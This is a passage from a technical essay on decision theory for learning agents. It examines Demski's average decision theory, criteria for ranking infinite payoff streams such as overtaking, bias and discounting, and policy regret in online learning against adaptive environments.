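In the first-choice example, $\delta$ is 1, the largest value possible with payoffs between 0 and 1, so the guarantee is trivial. If R gave a payoff of 0.95 to agents that had begun with L, $\delta$ would be 0.05 and switching to R would be a good decision. An agent could therefore rely on the theory if it knew $\delta$ was small, but it could not work out $\delta$ from the theory.

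After listing these problems, Demski still thought the approach had "the right flavor". He thought converging to the best strategy in the limit was about as good a property as one could hope for in a decision theory that allows for uncertainty about mathematics. The first-choice example is awkward for this view because the agent does converge to the best strategy, choosing exactly as "always R" would from round 3 on, but gains nothing by doing so.

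### Does it help that the rounds are not moments in time?

Demski has a possible reply, since he reads the rounds as separate versions of the agent, not as moments in time. On this reading, the version in round 1 plays L and the other versions' payoffs depend on what it does, but no early self ruins the agent's future.

An agent that pretends not to know which round it is in, as Demski describes the averaging, should want every version to play R, including the one in round 1. One might argue that the version in round 1 makes no mistake if it doesn't play R, since its own payoff is 0 either way and Demski averages only for the sake of the individual round. But he designed the theory to make an agent hand over $100 in one round because the same strategy earns $10,000 in others. *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) classes that bet among the problems where the gain goes to other possible selves,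 which the agent no longer believes are real when it decides. Playing R in round 1 is easier to justify, because that version loses nothing and the versions that benefit really do face their rounds.

The versions could achieve this if they all reasoned alike, since whatever settled the action in round 3 would also settle it in round 1. But they run the same algorithm on different information, because the version in round 3 has averages over two rounds and the version in round 1 has none. If the agent gets its estimates from a logical inductor, the early versions rely on a market that has hardly begun trading. Garrabrant makes a similar assumption in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, where an agent learns about untried actions from what happened when "simpler versions of yourself" took them.

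The rounds therefore have an order even without a clock. Demski later called this kind of order logical time. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (abramdemski, 2018) gives the example of a chess player who imagines moving a bishop, sees that the imagined game ends in defeat, and moves something else. The real game depends on the imagined one, so it is logically later. An agent can learn in the same way from smaller problems that resemble its own, including the same game between players with less time to think. Demski offers logical time as an informal aid to intuition and doesn't try to define it.

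Logical time also makes persistent effects look less contrived. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and offers a lift only if he can tell from the traveller's face that the traveller will pay on reaching town. In a comment on abramdemski's post, dranorter imagines that a logically earlier version of the traveller got the lift and didn't pay. The driver learned from this, and a logically later version, who wasn't expecting it, died in the desert. When someone predicts an agent by studying simpler versions of it, those versions' choices affect all the later ones, and the simpler versions are the least able to choose well.

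In the first-choice example, the version in round 1 could make up for its lack of experience by calculating ahead. Before round 1, it could work out that the average payoff over the first two rounds would be 0.5 for "always R" and 0.25 for "always L", and begin with R. But no fixed amount of looking ahead is enough for every problem. If R gave no reward until round 1,000, even to agents that had begun with R, an agent that calculated 500 rounds ahead would begin with L. Later rounds may also involve harder calculations, and Demski allows that an agent may be unable to work out even the payoffs of rounds before its own.

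A better defence is to change what counts as a round. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* says that the sequence is not meant to represent one long series of choices by a single agent, and suggests selecting one policy for the whole of such a series. In the first-choice example, an entire infinite run of L's and R's would then be a single round, with the run's long-run average as its payoff. This makes the rounds independent. If the agent plays "always L" in round 1, it finds before round 2 that "always R" would have averaged 1 instead of 0.5, and it plays R from the first action in every later round. Demski's theorem holds again, but the agent in round 1 still gets half the payoff it could have had over an infinite run. For an agent that lives only one such run, the theorem helps if its problem comes late in a sequence of similar problems whose results it can work out, but not if its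 problem comes first.

Policy selection has a milder version of the same difficulty. In problem $n$, the agent runs a logical inductor for a short time $f(n)$ and uses those early beliefs to select a policy, which then determines how the agent uses the inductor's beliefs at time $n$. This should avoid imitation. When $n$ is large, even the early beliefs would include the fact that the version in problem 1 played L, so a policy of playing R would look worthless. But in every problem, the agent now commits to a policy while it is poorly informed and must follow it once it is better informed. If $f(n)$ were the base-2 logarithm of $n$, the agent in problem 1,000,000 would select its policy after about 20 steps of calculation.

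A reply in the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* concedes that a policy chosen this early "could be terrible", because the inductor's first beliefs may be very bad. Letting the inductor run longer improves those beliefs, but by then it may have worked out the digit of pi, in which case the agent will refuse to pay. Demski found no principled way to choose $f$.

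## Would a finer ranking of infinite payoff streams make early choices count?

An agent that chooses a policy early has poor information. The long-run average also ignores payoffs that a well-informed agent might care about. To examine this second problem alone, suppose the agent knows its environment completely and only needs to find the best policy for it. Leike calls this planning, as opposed to learning. The agent can work out the stream of payoffs that every strategy would produce from round 1, so the only open question is how to rank the streams.

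For such an agent the plain average is often enough. In the first-choice example, "always R" averages 1 and "always L" averages 0.5, so the agent starts with R. The average gives no help when two streams tie, or when no strategy has the highest average. Three cases show the difficulty:

- **One lost point.** One strategy earns 0, 1, 1, 1, … and another earns 1, 1, 1, 1, …
- **A fading loss.** After the right first action the agent earns 1 in every round. After the wrong one it earns $1 - 1/n$ in round $n$.
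- **Endless delay.** An agent that waits for $k$ rounds earns nothing during the wait and $k/(k+1)$ in every round after it.

### Breaking a tie between averages

Economists who study growth over unlimited time often compare running totals. Their overtaking criterion goes back to work by von Weizsäcker in 1965 and Gale in 1967. As Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, defines it, a stream $u$ is at least as good as a stream $v$ if

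$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (u_t - v_t) \;\geq\; 0.$$

This means that for any positive deficit, however small, there is a round after which $u$'s running total never trails $v$'s by more than that. The gap between the totals can be finite even if both totals are infinite. In the case of one lost point, the stream of 1s is ahead by exactly 1 after every round, so it ranks higher.

The lead in running totals can also alternate forever. In an example of Jonsson's, an agent can take 2 now and then receive 0, 2, 0, 2, …, or take $c$ now and then receive 2, 0, 2, 0, … Both streams average 1 whatever $c$ is, so the long-run average ranks them equally. If $c$ is 0.5, the first option is 1.5 ahead after every odd round and 0.5 behind after every even round. Neither option permanently overtakes the other, and the same is true for any $c$ between 0 and 2.

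Veinott's average overtaking criterion of 1966 deals with this by averaging the gaps between the running totals. The average gap here is $1 - c$, so the agent should take the 2 if $c$ is below 1. The threshold is 1 because taking $c$ delays the other stream by one round, and a round of that stream is worth 1 on average.

The literature on Markov decision processes gets the same result with two numbers. The gain $g$ of a policy is its long-run average, and its bias is the total amount by which its payoffs differ from the gain:

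$$h = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (u_t - g).$$

If the running total of this sum oscillates, as in Jonsson's example, the bias is the average of the running total. A policy is gain optimal if no other policy has a higher gain, and bias optimal if it also has the highest bias among the gain-optimal policies. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes this as breaking ties by the extra reward at the start. The stream 1, 1, 1, … has a bias of 0, while 0, 1, 1, … has a bias of −1.

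Bias also gives the right decision in the earlier process where an agent can leave once for a reward of +1 or −1. Leaving has a bias equal to that reward, and staying has a bias of 0. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* outlines a way to approximate bias-optimal policies. The method estimates the best gain and bias, restricts the agent to actions that approximately fit those estimates, and then solves a second average-reward problem in which the payoff is the negative of the estimated bias.

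A third approach discounts rewards, giving round $n$ a weight of $\gamma^{n-1}$ for some factor $\gamma$ below 1. A policy is Blackwell optimal if, for every factor sufficiently close to 1, no policy has a higher discounted total. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, there is always a Blackwell optimal policy that depends only on the current state. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates this classical theorem. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Blackwell optimality to define the goal of training as a policy with the shortest average response among those with the highest accuracy.

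A difference in early rewards can be lost if we take the limit of the discount factor $\gamma$ before comparing streams. If we multiply each discounted total by $1-\gamma$, so that earning 1 forever is worth 1, the result approaches the long-run average as $\gamma$ approaches 1, provided the average exists. Nakamura (2025), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, credits Frobenius with a direct proof in 1880. The stream 0, 1, 1, … is then worth $\gamma$ and the stream 1, 1, 1, … is worth 1. Both values approach 1, although the stream of 1s is worth more for every $\gamma$ below 1. Blackwell optimality still counts the difference in the first reward because it compares policies before $\gamma$ reaches its limit.

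How close to 1 the discount factor must be depends on the problem. Suppose one strategy earns nothing for $m$ rounds and 1 per round after that, while another always earns 0.5. The first strategy has the higher discounted total when $\gamma^m > 0.5$, which requires a factor above 0.933 for $m = 10$ and above 0.9993 for $m = 1000$. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) concludes that no fixed factor is safe for every problem, and that the usual algorithms become unusable as the factor gets close to 1. Researchers are still working on the threshold, and *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) shows how to extend bounds for problems with one decision-maker to two-player games.

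### A loss that fades but never ends

In the earlier fading-loss example of tail-dependence, the total loss grows without bound but the average loss per round goes to zero. This example meets the condition of Demski's theorem, so the theorem's guarantee applies to an agent whose total loss is infinite.

Overtaking ranks the right first action higher, and no finite immediate bonus for the wrong one would change this. With a bonus of 14 points for the wrong action, the right one would still pull ahead after about 675,000 rounds. Every discount factor also favours the right action, by about 2.6 points at 0.9 and 6.9 at 0.999. Bias is harder to use, because the sum $-1 - 1/2 - 1/3 - \dots$ has no finite value. The wrong action is still infinitely worse, but the bias is no longer a number that an algorithm could solve for.

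A loss of this kind can't arise between two policies in a finite Markov decision process if each depends only on the current state. Jonsson uses the fact that such a policy's expected payoffs approach a repeating pattern exponentially fast. Each payoff stream is therefore a repeating pattern plus a remainder with a finite sum, and $1/n$ shrinks too slowly to be such a remainder. In this setting, an early action changes either the long-run average or the running totals by a bounded amount. The harder case requires infinitely many states or a policy that depends on the round number.

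### Endless delay

An agent that waits one round earns 0.5 per round forever after, and an agent that waits nine rounds earns 0.9. Waiting one more round always raises the long-run average, so no waiting time is best. An agent that always picks the better of stopping now and waiting one more round never stops, so it earns 0.

Overtaking doesn't help, because it ranks every wait below one that is a round longer. After round $k^2 + 3k + 1$, waiting $k+1$ rounds has earned the same total as waiting $k$ rounds, and it is ahead from then on. For example, waiting three rounds and waiting four have both earned 12 points after round 19, and waiting four is ahead from round 20. Bias can't help either, since it only breaks ties for the highest gain, and there is no highest gain.

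Hutter gives a similar example in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006), with a single payoff of $(k-1)/k$ in place of a permanent one. An agent that knows it will live for $m$ rounds should collect in round $m$, so the best time to collect gets later without limit as $m$ grows. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an agent can earn $l$ days of holiday by working $\sqrt{l}$ days in a row. With a lifetime of 110 days, it should work for 10 and rest for 100. With 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. With an infinite lifetime, it never stops working.

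These examples all arise because the long-run average depends entirely on what happens eventually. An agent that waits a million rounds behaves just like one that waits forever until the million rounds are over, yet its long-run average is nearly 1 instead of 0. The agent that waits forever never reaches the rewards that follow the wait.

An agent could accept a result slightly below the best. Waiting 99 rounds gives an average of 0.99, and no strategy can beat that by more than 0.01. Alternatively, if the agent had a finite list of strategies and the longest wait on it were 99 rounds, that wait would be the best. But someone would have to choose the tolerance or the list, since the ranking of streams doesn't determine either.

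### Discounting and its price

A fixed discount factor does determine when to stop. With a factor of 0.9, waiting $k$ rounds gives a discounted total reward of $10 \times 0.9^k \times k/(k+1)$.

| Rounds waited | Payoff in every later round | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 5.40 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 5.47 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 5.25 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 3.17 |
| forever | none | 0 |

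The best wait is three rounds. Discounting works because distant rounds carry very little weight, so two strategies that agree for a long time have nearly equal totals. Waiting a million rounds is therefore worth almost as little as waiting forever. Leike cites a general result that an optimal policy exists whenever payoffs are bounded, the discount weights have a finite sum, and the agent has finitely many actions and possible observations.

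However, the best wait is 31 rounds at a discount factor of 0.999 and 316 at 0.99999. No single wait stays best as the factor approaches 1, so there is no Blackwell-optimal policy. This doesn't contradict the classical theorem, which assumes finitely many states. Here the agent's state includes the number of rounds waited, which has no upper limit.

Discounting makes early payoffs count, but it can also make an early action's lasting consequences count for almost nothing. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can choose in round 1 between an immediate payoff of 0.001 and a payoff of 1 in every round after the 100th. The later payoffs have a discounted total of less than 0.0003, so the agent takes the 0.001 and gives up a long-run average of 1. An agent that maximized the long-run average would have correctly chosen the later payoffs.

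Hutter discusses two alternatives. One is for the agent to look a fixed number of rounds ahead from the current round. In his single-payoff example, an agent that looks two rounds ahead always finds it better to collect next round than now, so it always plans to collect next round and never does. The other is to give round $n$ a weight of about $1/n^2$. An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.95 always has about half its remaining weight in the next 14 rounds, but with these weights the agent looks ahead roughly in proportion to its age. It also sticks to its plans, because the weight of each round is fixed from the start. In the case of endless delay, a weight of $1/(n(n+1))$ makes waiting $k$ rounds worth $k/(k+1)^2$, so the agent waits one round and stops.

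### Is it reasonable to ignore finitely many payoffs?

Economists have argued about this for streams in which each payoff is the welfare of one generation. Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, objects that long-run averages ignore any finite number of generations, however large. She calls this a dictatorship of the future, since the ranking depends only on the tails of the streams.

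Chichilnisky objects equally to a dictatorship of the present, in which finitely many generations settle any strict preference. Discounted sums have this defect. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a stream that is ahead by 0.01 stays ahead however the payoffs after round 73 change. She estimates that at 5 per cent a year, the output of the whole earth 200 years from now is worth a few hundred thousand dollars today. That estimate is too low. Discounting at 5 per cent for 200 years divides a sum by about 17,000, so an output of tens of trillions would be worth over a billion dollars today, which is still very little for a year of the whole world's output.

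In *What Is Sustainable Development?* (1997), she shows that a ranking can avoid both dictatorships. Her criterion has the form

$$W(u) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \lambda_n u_n + \varphi(u),$$

where the weights $\lambda_n$ are positive and have a finite sum, and $\varphi$ depends only on the tail and equals a positive multiple of the limit of the payoffs if they have one. Given some assumptions about continuity and independence, she proves that every ranking which avoids both dictatorships and responds to every generation's welfare is a sum of these two kinds.

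This criterion counts the lost point and the fading loss, but it prevents endless delay only with the right weights. Suppose the first part is a discounted sum with a factor of 0.9, scaled so that a constant payoff of 1 is worth 1, and the second part is the limit of the payoffs. If the two parts have equal weight, the best wait is five rounds. If the discounted part has less than about 22 per cent of the weight, waiting longer eventually becomes worthwhile again, so there is no best wait.

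The case for averages starts from the idea that a payoff is worth the same in whichever round it arrives, so swapping two rounds should make no difference. Nakamura quotes Ramsey, who in 1928 called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". Suppose we also want to give every stream a finite value by adding up the value of its parts. Every round must then have the same weight $w$. The stream of 1s must be worth at least as much as its first $N$ payoffs, which are worth $Nw$, for every $N$. Its value can be finite only if $w$ is zero, so a single payoff adds nothing to a stream's value.

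Diamond proved more generally in 1965 that no complete and continuous ranking can both treat any two generations equally and rank a stream higher whenever some generation gains and none loses. Pivato and Fleurbaey (2024) survey the many results of this kind in *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*. Overtaking keeps equal treatment and counts every gain, but leaves some pairs of streams unranked. Nakamura considers completeness and continuity too important to give up, and instead weakens the requirement about gains so that a stream must rank higher only if every generation gains at least some fixed amount. Neither the lost point nor the fading loss meets this condition. In the fading loss, the right action gives a higher payoff in every round, but the gain eventually drops below any fixed amount.

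Others derive averaging from different principles. In *A Characterization of Cesàro Average Utility*, Pivato (2020) determines when a preference over infinite sequences amounts to comparing long-run averages of some continuous utility function. According to Nakamura, Pivato's key axiom is separability, the principle that people unaffected by a choice shouldn't influence how we rank the options. In *A simple and general axiomatization of average utility maximization for infinite streams*, Li and Wakker (2024) derive a very general version that requires only that all repeating sequences be included. They also interpret averaging as a model of patience, which suits a single agent better than an argument about fairness between generations.

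Averaging isn't a complete ranking either, because some streams have no average, such as the earlier one with blocks of doubling length. Chichilnisky's example of a stream with no average has blocks of length 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, but Hutter shows that such a stream has an average of 1/2.

In a finite Markov decision process, a ranking can treat rounds equally and still count early payoffs. Jonsson shows that average overtaking treats rounds equally, counts every gain, and ranks every pair of streams from policies that look only at the current state. He also shows that any ranking that satisfies a short list of such axioms must agree with it on these streams. For an agent in this setting, bias is a better standard than the average alone, and ignoring finitely many payoffs is a mistake it can avoid without lowering its long-run average. The case for the average is stronger with infinitely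 many states, because the alternatives can then leave streams unranked.

Even under a dictatorship of the future, an early action that changes the tail of a payoff stream can determine how that stream ranks against others. Chichilnisky notes that discounted and sustainable choices differ most when decisions are irreversible.

### A better ranking doesn't tell the agent what to do first

All of these criteria compare streams that the agent knows its strategies would produce. Now suppose the agent faces Leike's choice between heaven and hell without knowing which of two actions leads where. The average, overtaking, bias and discounting all rank a stream of 1s above a stream of 0s, but the agent can't use that ranking to choose an action without some way of weighing the two possibilities, such as a prior.

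A finer ranking can even make it impossible for a learning agent to be optimal in every world it might face. The earlier two-lever agent, which switches if its first pull earns nothing, is optimal by the long-run average whichever lever is good. By overtaking or bias, it falls one point short of the best strategy in the world where its first pull was wrong. Any agent that starts with a definite pull falls short in one of the two worlds, and tossing a coin doesn't avoid the loss, so no agent is optimal in both.

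## Which early mistakes can a learner make up for?

The agent with two levers loses at most one point by pulling the wrong lever first, however long it plays. In Leike's environment, an agent that takes the wrong first action loses a point in every later round. Neither agent could have known which first action was right, so the difference comes from the environments. Describing the environments where a learner can make up for its mistakes requires a measure of how much reward is lost through a mistake, and the most common measure leaves out lasting losses.

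### Two kinds of regret

Online learning is the study of learners that choose repeatedly while an opponent or environment determines the payoffs. Researchers measure performance by regret, which is how much less payoff a learner gets than some alternative would have given it. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue that the standard definition of regret is inadequate when payoffs depend on past actions, and they propose a second one. They use losses, defined as 1 minus the payoff, but the formulas below use payoffs.

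Let $a_1, \dots, a_T$ be the learner's actions over $T$ rounds, and let $a$ be a single fixed action. The standard regret is

$$R_T = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{T} \bigl(u_n(a_1,\dots,a_{n-1},a) - u_n(a_1,\dots,a_{n-1},a_n)\bigr)\right],$$

and the policy regret is

$$P_T = \max_a \; \sum_{n=1}^{T} u_n(a,\dots,a) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{T} u_n(a_1,\dots,a_n)\right].$$

The expectations average over the learner's random choices. Standard regret uses the reward $a$ would have given in each round after the actions the learner actually took. Policy regret uses the reward $a$ would have given if the learner had played it since round 1. The two are equal if each reward depends only on the current action. For either kind, a learner does well in the long run if its regret grows more slowly than $T$, because the regret per round then goes to zero.

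The first-choice example separates the two measures. These are the figures after 1,000 rounds:

| Learner | Total payoff | Standard regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always R | 999 | 0 | 0 |
| Always L | 499.5 | 0 | 499.5 |
| Average decision theory, starting with L | 0.5 | 499 | 998.5 |

Standard regret detects imitation, since the agent that switches to R could have earned 0.5 per round by going back to L. An agent that always plays L has no standard regret despite its neglect, because once it has started with L, playing R in any single round would earn it nothing.

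Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can reduce its standard regret by damaging its own prospects, and they describe such a learner as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Suppose that after one particular action, the reward in the next round is 0 whatever the learner does. A learner that repeats this action gets no reward from round 2 on, but any other action after the same past would also get 0, so the learner's standard regret stops growing.

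### A perfect record with high regret

Conversely, a learner can have high standard regret without having made a mistake. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) use rewards that depend on the learner's last two actions. If those two actions differ, the next reward is 0 whatever the learner does. If they are the same, the next reward is 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching.

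A learner that always plays $a$ earns 1/2 per round. No other strategy has a higher long-run average, because every payoff of 1 requires a change of action, and the round after a change has a payoff of 0. Always playing $b$ would also earn 1/2 per round, so the policy regret is 0. But in each round the last two actions were both $a$, so the standard regret calculation uses a payoff of 1 for $b$ every time. After 1,000 rounds the learner has a standard regret of about 500, although always playing $b$ would not have earned those extra points.

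Arora, Dinitz and colleagues use this construction to state a stronger theorem, that every sequence of actions with low regret of one kind has high regret of the other. This seems too strong for the payoffs just described. Playing $a, a, b, b, a, a, \dots$ earns 1 and 0 alternately, so it also averages 1/2 and has a policy regret close to 0. With the same past actions, either fixed action would have averaged only 3/8, so the standard regret is negative. The construction does show that a learner can have low policy regret and high standard regret, so policy regret is not simply a stricter version of the standard measure.

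The conflict disappears in some games between two self-interested players. If both use learning rules with low standard regret, and neither rule reacts much to changes in the other player's last few actions, then both players also have low policy regret. Several common learning rules meet this condition. However, the result gives no protection against persistent effects, because it uses a version of policy regret that replaces only the learner's last $m$ actions and keeps the earlier ones. If $m$ is 100 and a bad first action lowers the reward by one point in every later round, this version includes only 99 of those lost points, however long the game lasts.

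*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) discusses a 2013 measure with a similar limitation. The measure treats the game as if it restarted every $k+1$ rounds, but the opponent in an ordinary repeated game remembers everything from the beginning.

### Why no learner can always keep policy regret low

Policy regret includes lasting damage, but no learner can guarantee that it will grow more slowly than $T$ in every environment. The proof by Arora, Dekel and Tewari is short. Take any learner, and let $x$ be an action that it plays in round 1 with some probability $p > 0$. Now let round 1 pay 1 for every action, and let the later payoffs be

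$$u_n(a_1,\dots,a_n) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_1 = x,\\ 1 & \text{if } a_1 \neq x,\end{cases} \qquad n \geq 2.$$

With probability $p$, the learner loses one point in each of the $T-1$ rounds after the first. Any action other than $x$, played from the start, loses nothing. Hence

$$P_T = p\,(T-1).$$

The original proof gives this as $pT$, but round 1 adds nothing, so the exact figure is $p(T-1)$. The standard regret is 0 because the action in a round never affects that round's payoff.

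With two actions, the learner plays one of them first with probability at least 1/2, so its policy regret in the worse environment is at least 499.5 after 1,000 rounds. More actions can increase this regret. Suppose there are ten, and later rounds give a reward of 1 only if the learner began with the action it was least likely to choose. It plays that action first with probability at most 1/10, so its expected loss is at least 0.9 in every round after the first.

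By the theorem, every learner does badly in some environment, but that environment depends on the learner, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular algorithm is bad. A learner that never starts with $x$ has no policy regret in the environment above, but does badly in a different one. With two actions, a learner can toss a fair coin in round 1 to limit its expected loss to half a point per later round in either environment, and no learner can guarantee less.

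A different example in the same paper exposes a weakness of EXP3, a standard algorithm that assigns a probability to each action and updates the probabilities as it observes payoffs. An opponent runs a copy of EXP3 and sets the loss for each action equal to the probability that EXP3 gives it. With $k$ actions, the probabilities all approach $1/k$, so EXP3 loses about $1/k$ in every round. If the learner had played the same action every time, its average loss would have gone to zero. The high policy regret here comes from how EXP3 keeps responding, not from any single first action.

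The general proof relies on the learner having observed nothing before round 1, so that its first action has the same probabilities in every environment. If an agent can calculate the consequences before it acts, its first action can depend on the environment, and it can avoid the action with bad consequences.

Average decision theory doesn't use this possibility, because its averages cover only past rounds. Its first choice is therefore no better informed than an ordinary learner's.

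Leike gives a similar impossibility result, taken from Hutter, for a stricter kind of regret that compares the learner with the best strategy of any kind. In one environment, the first action leads to either heaven or hell, and a second environment is the same with the two actions swapped. Over $m$ rounds, an agent that doesn't randomize its first action has a regret of $m$ in one environment and 0 in the other. We can therefore guarantee slowly growing regret only if we exclude some environments.

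### Bounded memory

Arora, Dekel and Tewari consider only environments with bounded memory $m$, where the payoff $u_n$ depends only on the current action and the $m$ actions before it. For example, a penalty for switching actions requires a memory of 1. The environment in the impossibility proof has no such bound, because the payoff in round 1,000,000 still depends on the action in round 1.

Bounded memory implies tail-dependence, the condition in Demski's theorem. Suppose two strategies $B$ and $C$ choose the same actions from round $k$ on. From round $k+m$ on, they agree about the current action and the $m$ before it, so they earn the same payoffs. With payoffs between 0 and 1, this gives

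$$|A_n(B) - A_n(C)| \;\leq\; \frac{k+m-1}{n} \;\longrightarrow\; 0.$$

If one average has a limit, the other has the same limit. This can also happen when the memory grows without bound. For example, if the payoff in round $n$ depended on the most recent half of the agent's actions, $B$ and $C$ would still earn the same payoffs from about round $2k$ on.

An ordinary learner has to get by without the logical counterfactual. In what researchers call the bandit setting, it sees only the payoff of the action it takes, and after a change of action that payoff may still reflect what it did before. Arora, Dekel and Tewari's solution is to make the learner keep each action for a while. Their mini-batch method works as follows:

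1. Divide the $T$ rounds into batches of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau$ greater than $m$.
2. At the start of each batch, get an action from an ordinary algorithm with low standard regret, and play it for the whole batch.
3. At the end, report the batch's average payoff to the algorithm as if the batch had been one round.

If the algorithm has a standard regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the policy regret of the mini-batch version is at most

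$$\tau\, R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

The first term is the algorithm's regret over about $T/\tau$ batches, multiplied by the $\tau$ rounds in each batch. The second term covers the first $m$ rounds of each batch, when payoffs may still depend on the previous batch's action. After those $m$ rounds, the payoffs are the same as if the learner had always played its current action. The last term covers any rounds left over at the end.

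Longer batches reduce the second term, but they give the algorithm fewer chances to learn, which increases the first. For EXP3 with $k$ actions, $R(J)$ is $\sqrt{7Jk\ln k}$. The best batch length is then proportional to $T^{1/3}$, and the policy regret is at most about

$$(m+1)\,(7k\ln k)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

With two actions, a memory of 1 and a million rounds, each batch has 47 rounds and the bound is about 42,700 points, or 0.043 per round. After only 1,000 rounds, the best bound is about 0.43 per round, which is a weak guarantee. The learner doesn't need to know $m$, since the batches get longer as $T$ grows and eventually exceed any fixed memory.

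No algorithm can improve much on the $T^{2/3}$ rate in general. In *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, Feng and Loh (2018) prove that for every learner there are payoffs with a memory of 1 that produce a policy regret of at least $T^{2/3}/(500\log_2 T)$, even if the learner sees the payoff of every action in each round. In their construction, the informative part of each payoff depends on the previous action, so seeing all the current payoffs tells the learner only about the action it took in the previous round. The bound shows how fast regret must grow, but its value is small, at about one point after a million rounds.

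*Learning-Augmented Algorithms for MTS with Bandit Access to Multiple Predictors* (2025) derives a policy regret bound for this setting from a method for metrical task systems. In these problems, an agent incurs a loss both for its current state and for moving to another.

All these guarantees compare the learner with a fixed action. A guarantee that compares it with every sequence of actions is much harder to achieve, even with bounded memory. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (2022) describes a game with a hidden sequence of $m$ actions, where a player that repeats the sequence avoids all loss at least once every $m$ rounds. No learner can efficiently match the best sequence in every such game. With two actions and $m = 30$, there are over a billion sequences. The learner can still play the right sequence later, whatever its early actions were, but that sequence takes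 too long to find.

### Fading memory

A strict limit on memory is unrealistic if old actions have small effects that never disappear. In *Online Convex Optimization with Unbounded Memory*, Kumar, Dean and Kleinberg (2022) allow losses to depend on the whole history. They replace the length of memory with a measure of how strongly past decisions can influence present losses, and apply this to the control of physical systems and to predictions that change the behaviour they are meant to predict.

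Suppose an action can change the payoff $j$ rounds later by at most $0.9^j$. The action may affect every later round, but its total effect is at most 9 points. The payoffs of two convergent strategies then get closer and closer, so their long-run averages are equal. The earlier fading loss of $1/n$ also disappears from the average, but its total is infinite.

*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) instead lets the opponent remember everything, but limits its total sensitivity to the learner's history to at most order $\sqrt{T}$. An action that reduced the payoff in every later round $n$ by $1/\sqrt{n}$ would lose the learner about $2\sqrt{T}$ points, which is 2,000 after a million rounds, or 0.002 per round. This condition is neither weaker nor stronger than bounded memory, because it allows unlimited memory, but a penalty for changing actions can violate it even when the opponent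 remembers only the previous round.

A learner can beat the $T^{2/3}$ rate if the opponent responds in a regular way. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) studies an episodic game in which the learner sees only part of the state and the opponent adapts to the learner's last $m$ policies. The opponent always responds to the same policies in the same way, and to similar policies in similar ways. The algorithm estimates how the game and the opponent work, then picks the policy that looks best under the most optimistic model that fits the data. It keeps that policy for a series of episodes unless the data contradict the model.

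The policy regret of this algorithm is of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, when the other features of the problem are fixed. A matching lower bound shows that this rate is the best possible. The learner changes policy rarely, so the opponent's memory adds only a term proportional to $m\log T$. The 2012 bounds are weaker because they apply even when payoffs change arbitrarily from round to round. Arora extends the result to opponents whose memory is unlimited but fades geometrically.

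### Processes where every state stays reachable

In some environments, such as a finite Markov decision process where every state remains reachable, an agent can recover from early mistakes because it can always return to the good states. Bounded memory with a fixed payoff rule is a special case in which the state is the list of the last $m$ actions, so the agent can reach any state in $m$ steps. But with $k$ actions there are $k^m$ states, or 1,024 for two actions and a memory of 10. Mini-batching avoids this exponential growth by comparing the learner only with fixed actions.

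For these processes, the result of Auer and colleagues described earlier bounds the learner's shortfall, measured from the start against the best strategy of any kind, by order $dS\sqrt{At}$. Leike also reports a lower bound of order $\sqrt{dSAt}$, so growth with the square root of time is unavoidable. He mentions a result by Nguyen and colleagues for learners that don't know how to summarise their history as a state. Such a learner can still achieve a regret of about $t^{2/3}$ if it has a countable list of possible summaries and the resulting process has no traps.

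This kind of reachability doesn't imply tail-dependence. For example, suppose an agent earns 1 in each round it ends in room A and 0 in each round it ends in room B. It starts in A and can stay or switch rooms in every round. "Always stay" has a long-run average reward of 1. "Switch in round 1, then always stay" has an average of 0, although the two strategies choose the same action from round 2 on.

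Average decision theory can fail here through imitation, as in the first-choice example. An agent that has these two strategies on its list and starts with the second moves to B, switches to "always stay", and stays in B forever. A single move would fix the problem, but neither strategy moves at that point. Demski's strategies assign an action to each round number, so their actions can't depend on which room the agent is in. A learner that takes account of the room can try both rooms and lose only a few points.

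The ability to recover helps only an agent that acts on its actual situation. Tail-dependence is a different requirement, under which a mistake stops mattering even if the agent's later actions don't correct it.

### Recovery without a model of states

Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, look for the weakest conditions that still let an agent learn. They allow each payoff to depend in any way on the entire history and don't assume the agent knows anything about states. The agent knows only that its environment is on some countable list.

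The simplest condition is that the environment is recoverable, meaning that after any finite sequence of actions, some strategy can still achieve the best possible long-run average reward. If that average keeps fluctuating, the condition applies to the upper limit of its fluctuations. This condition is too weak, because recovery may take too long.

The stronger condition, value-stability, also requires fast recovery. Compare an agent that has been acting optimally since round 1 with one that makes arbitrary choices before round $k$ and only then learns what the environment is. Write $u_i^*$ for the first agent's payoffs and $u_i$ for the second agent's. If chance plays no part, value-stability means that the second agent can act so that, for every $n$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$,

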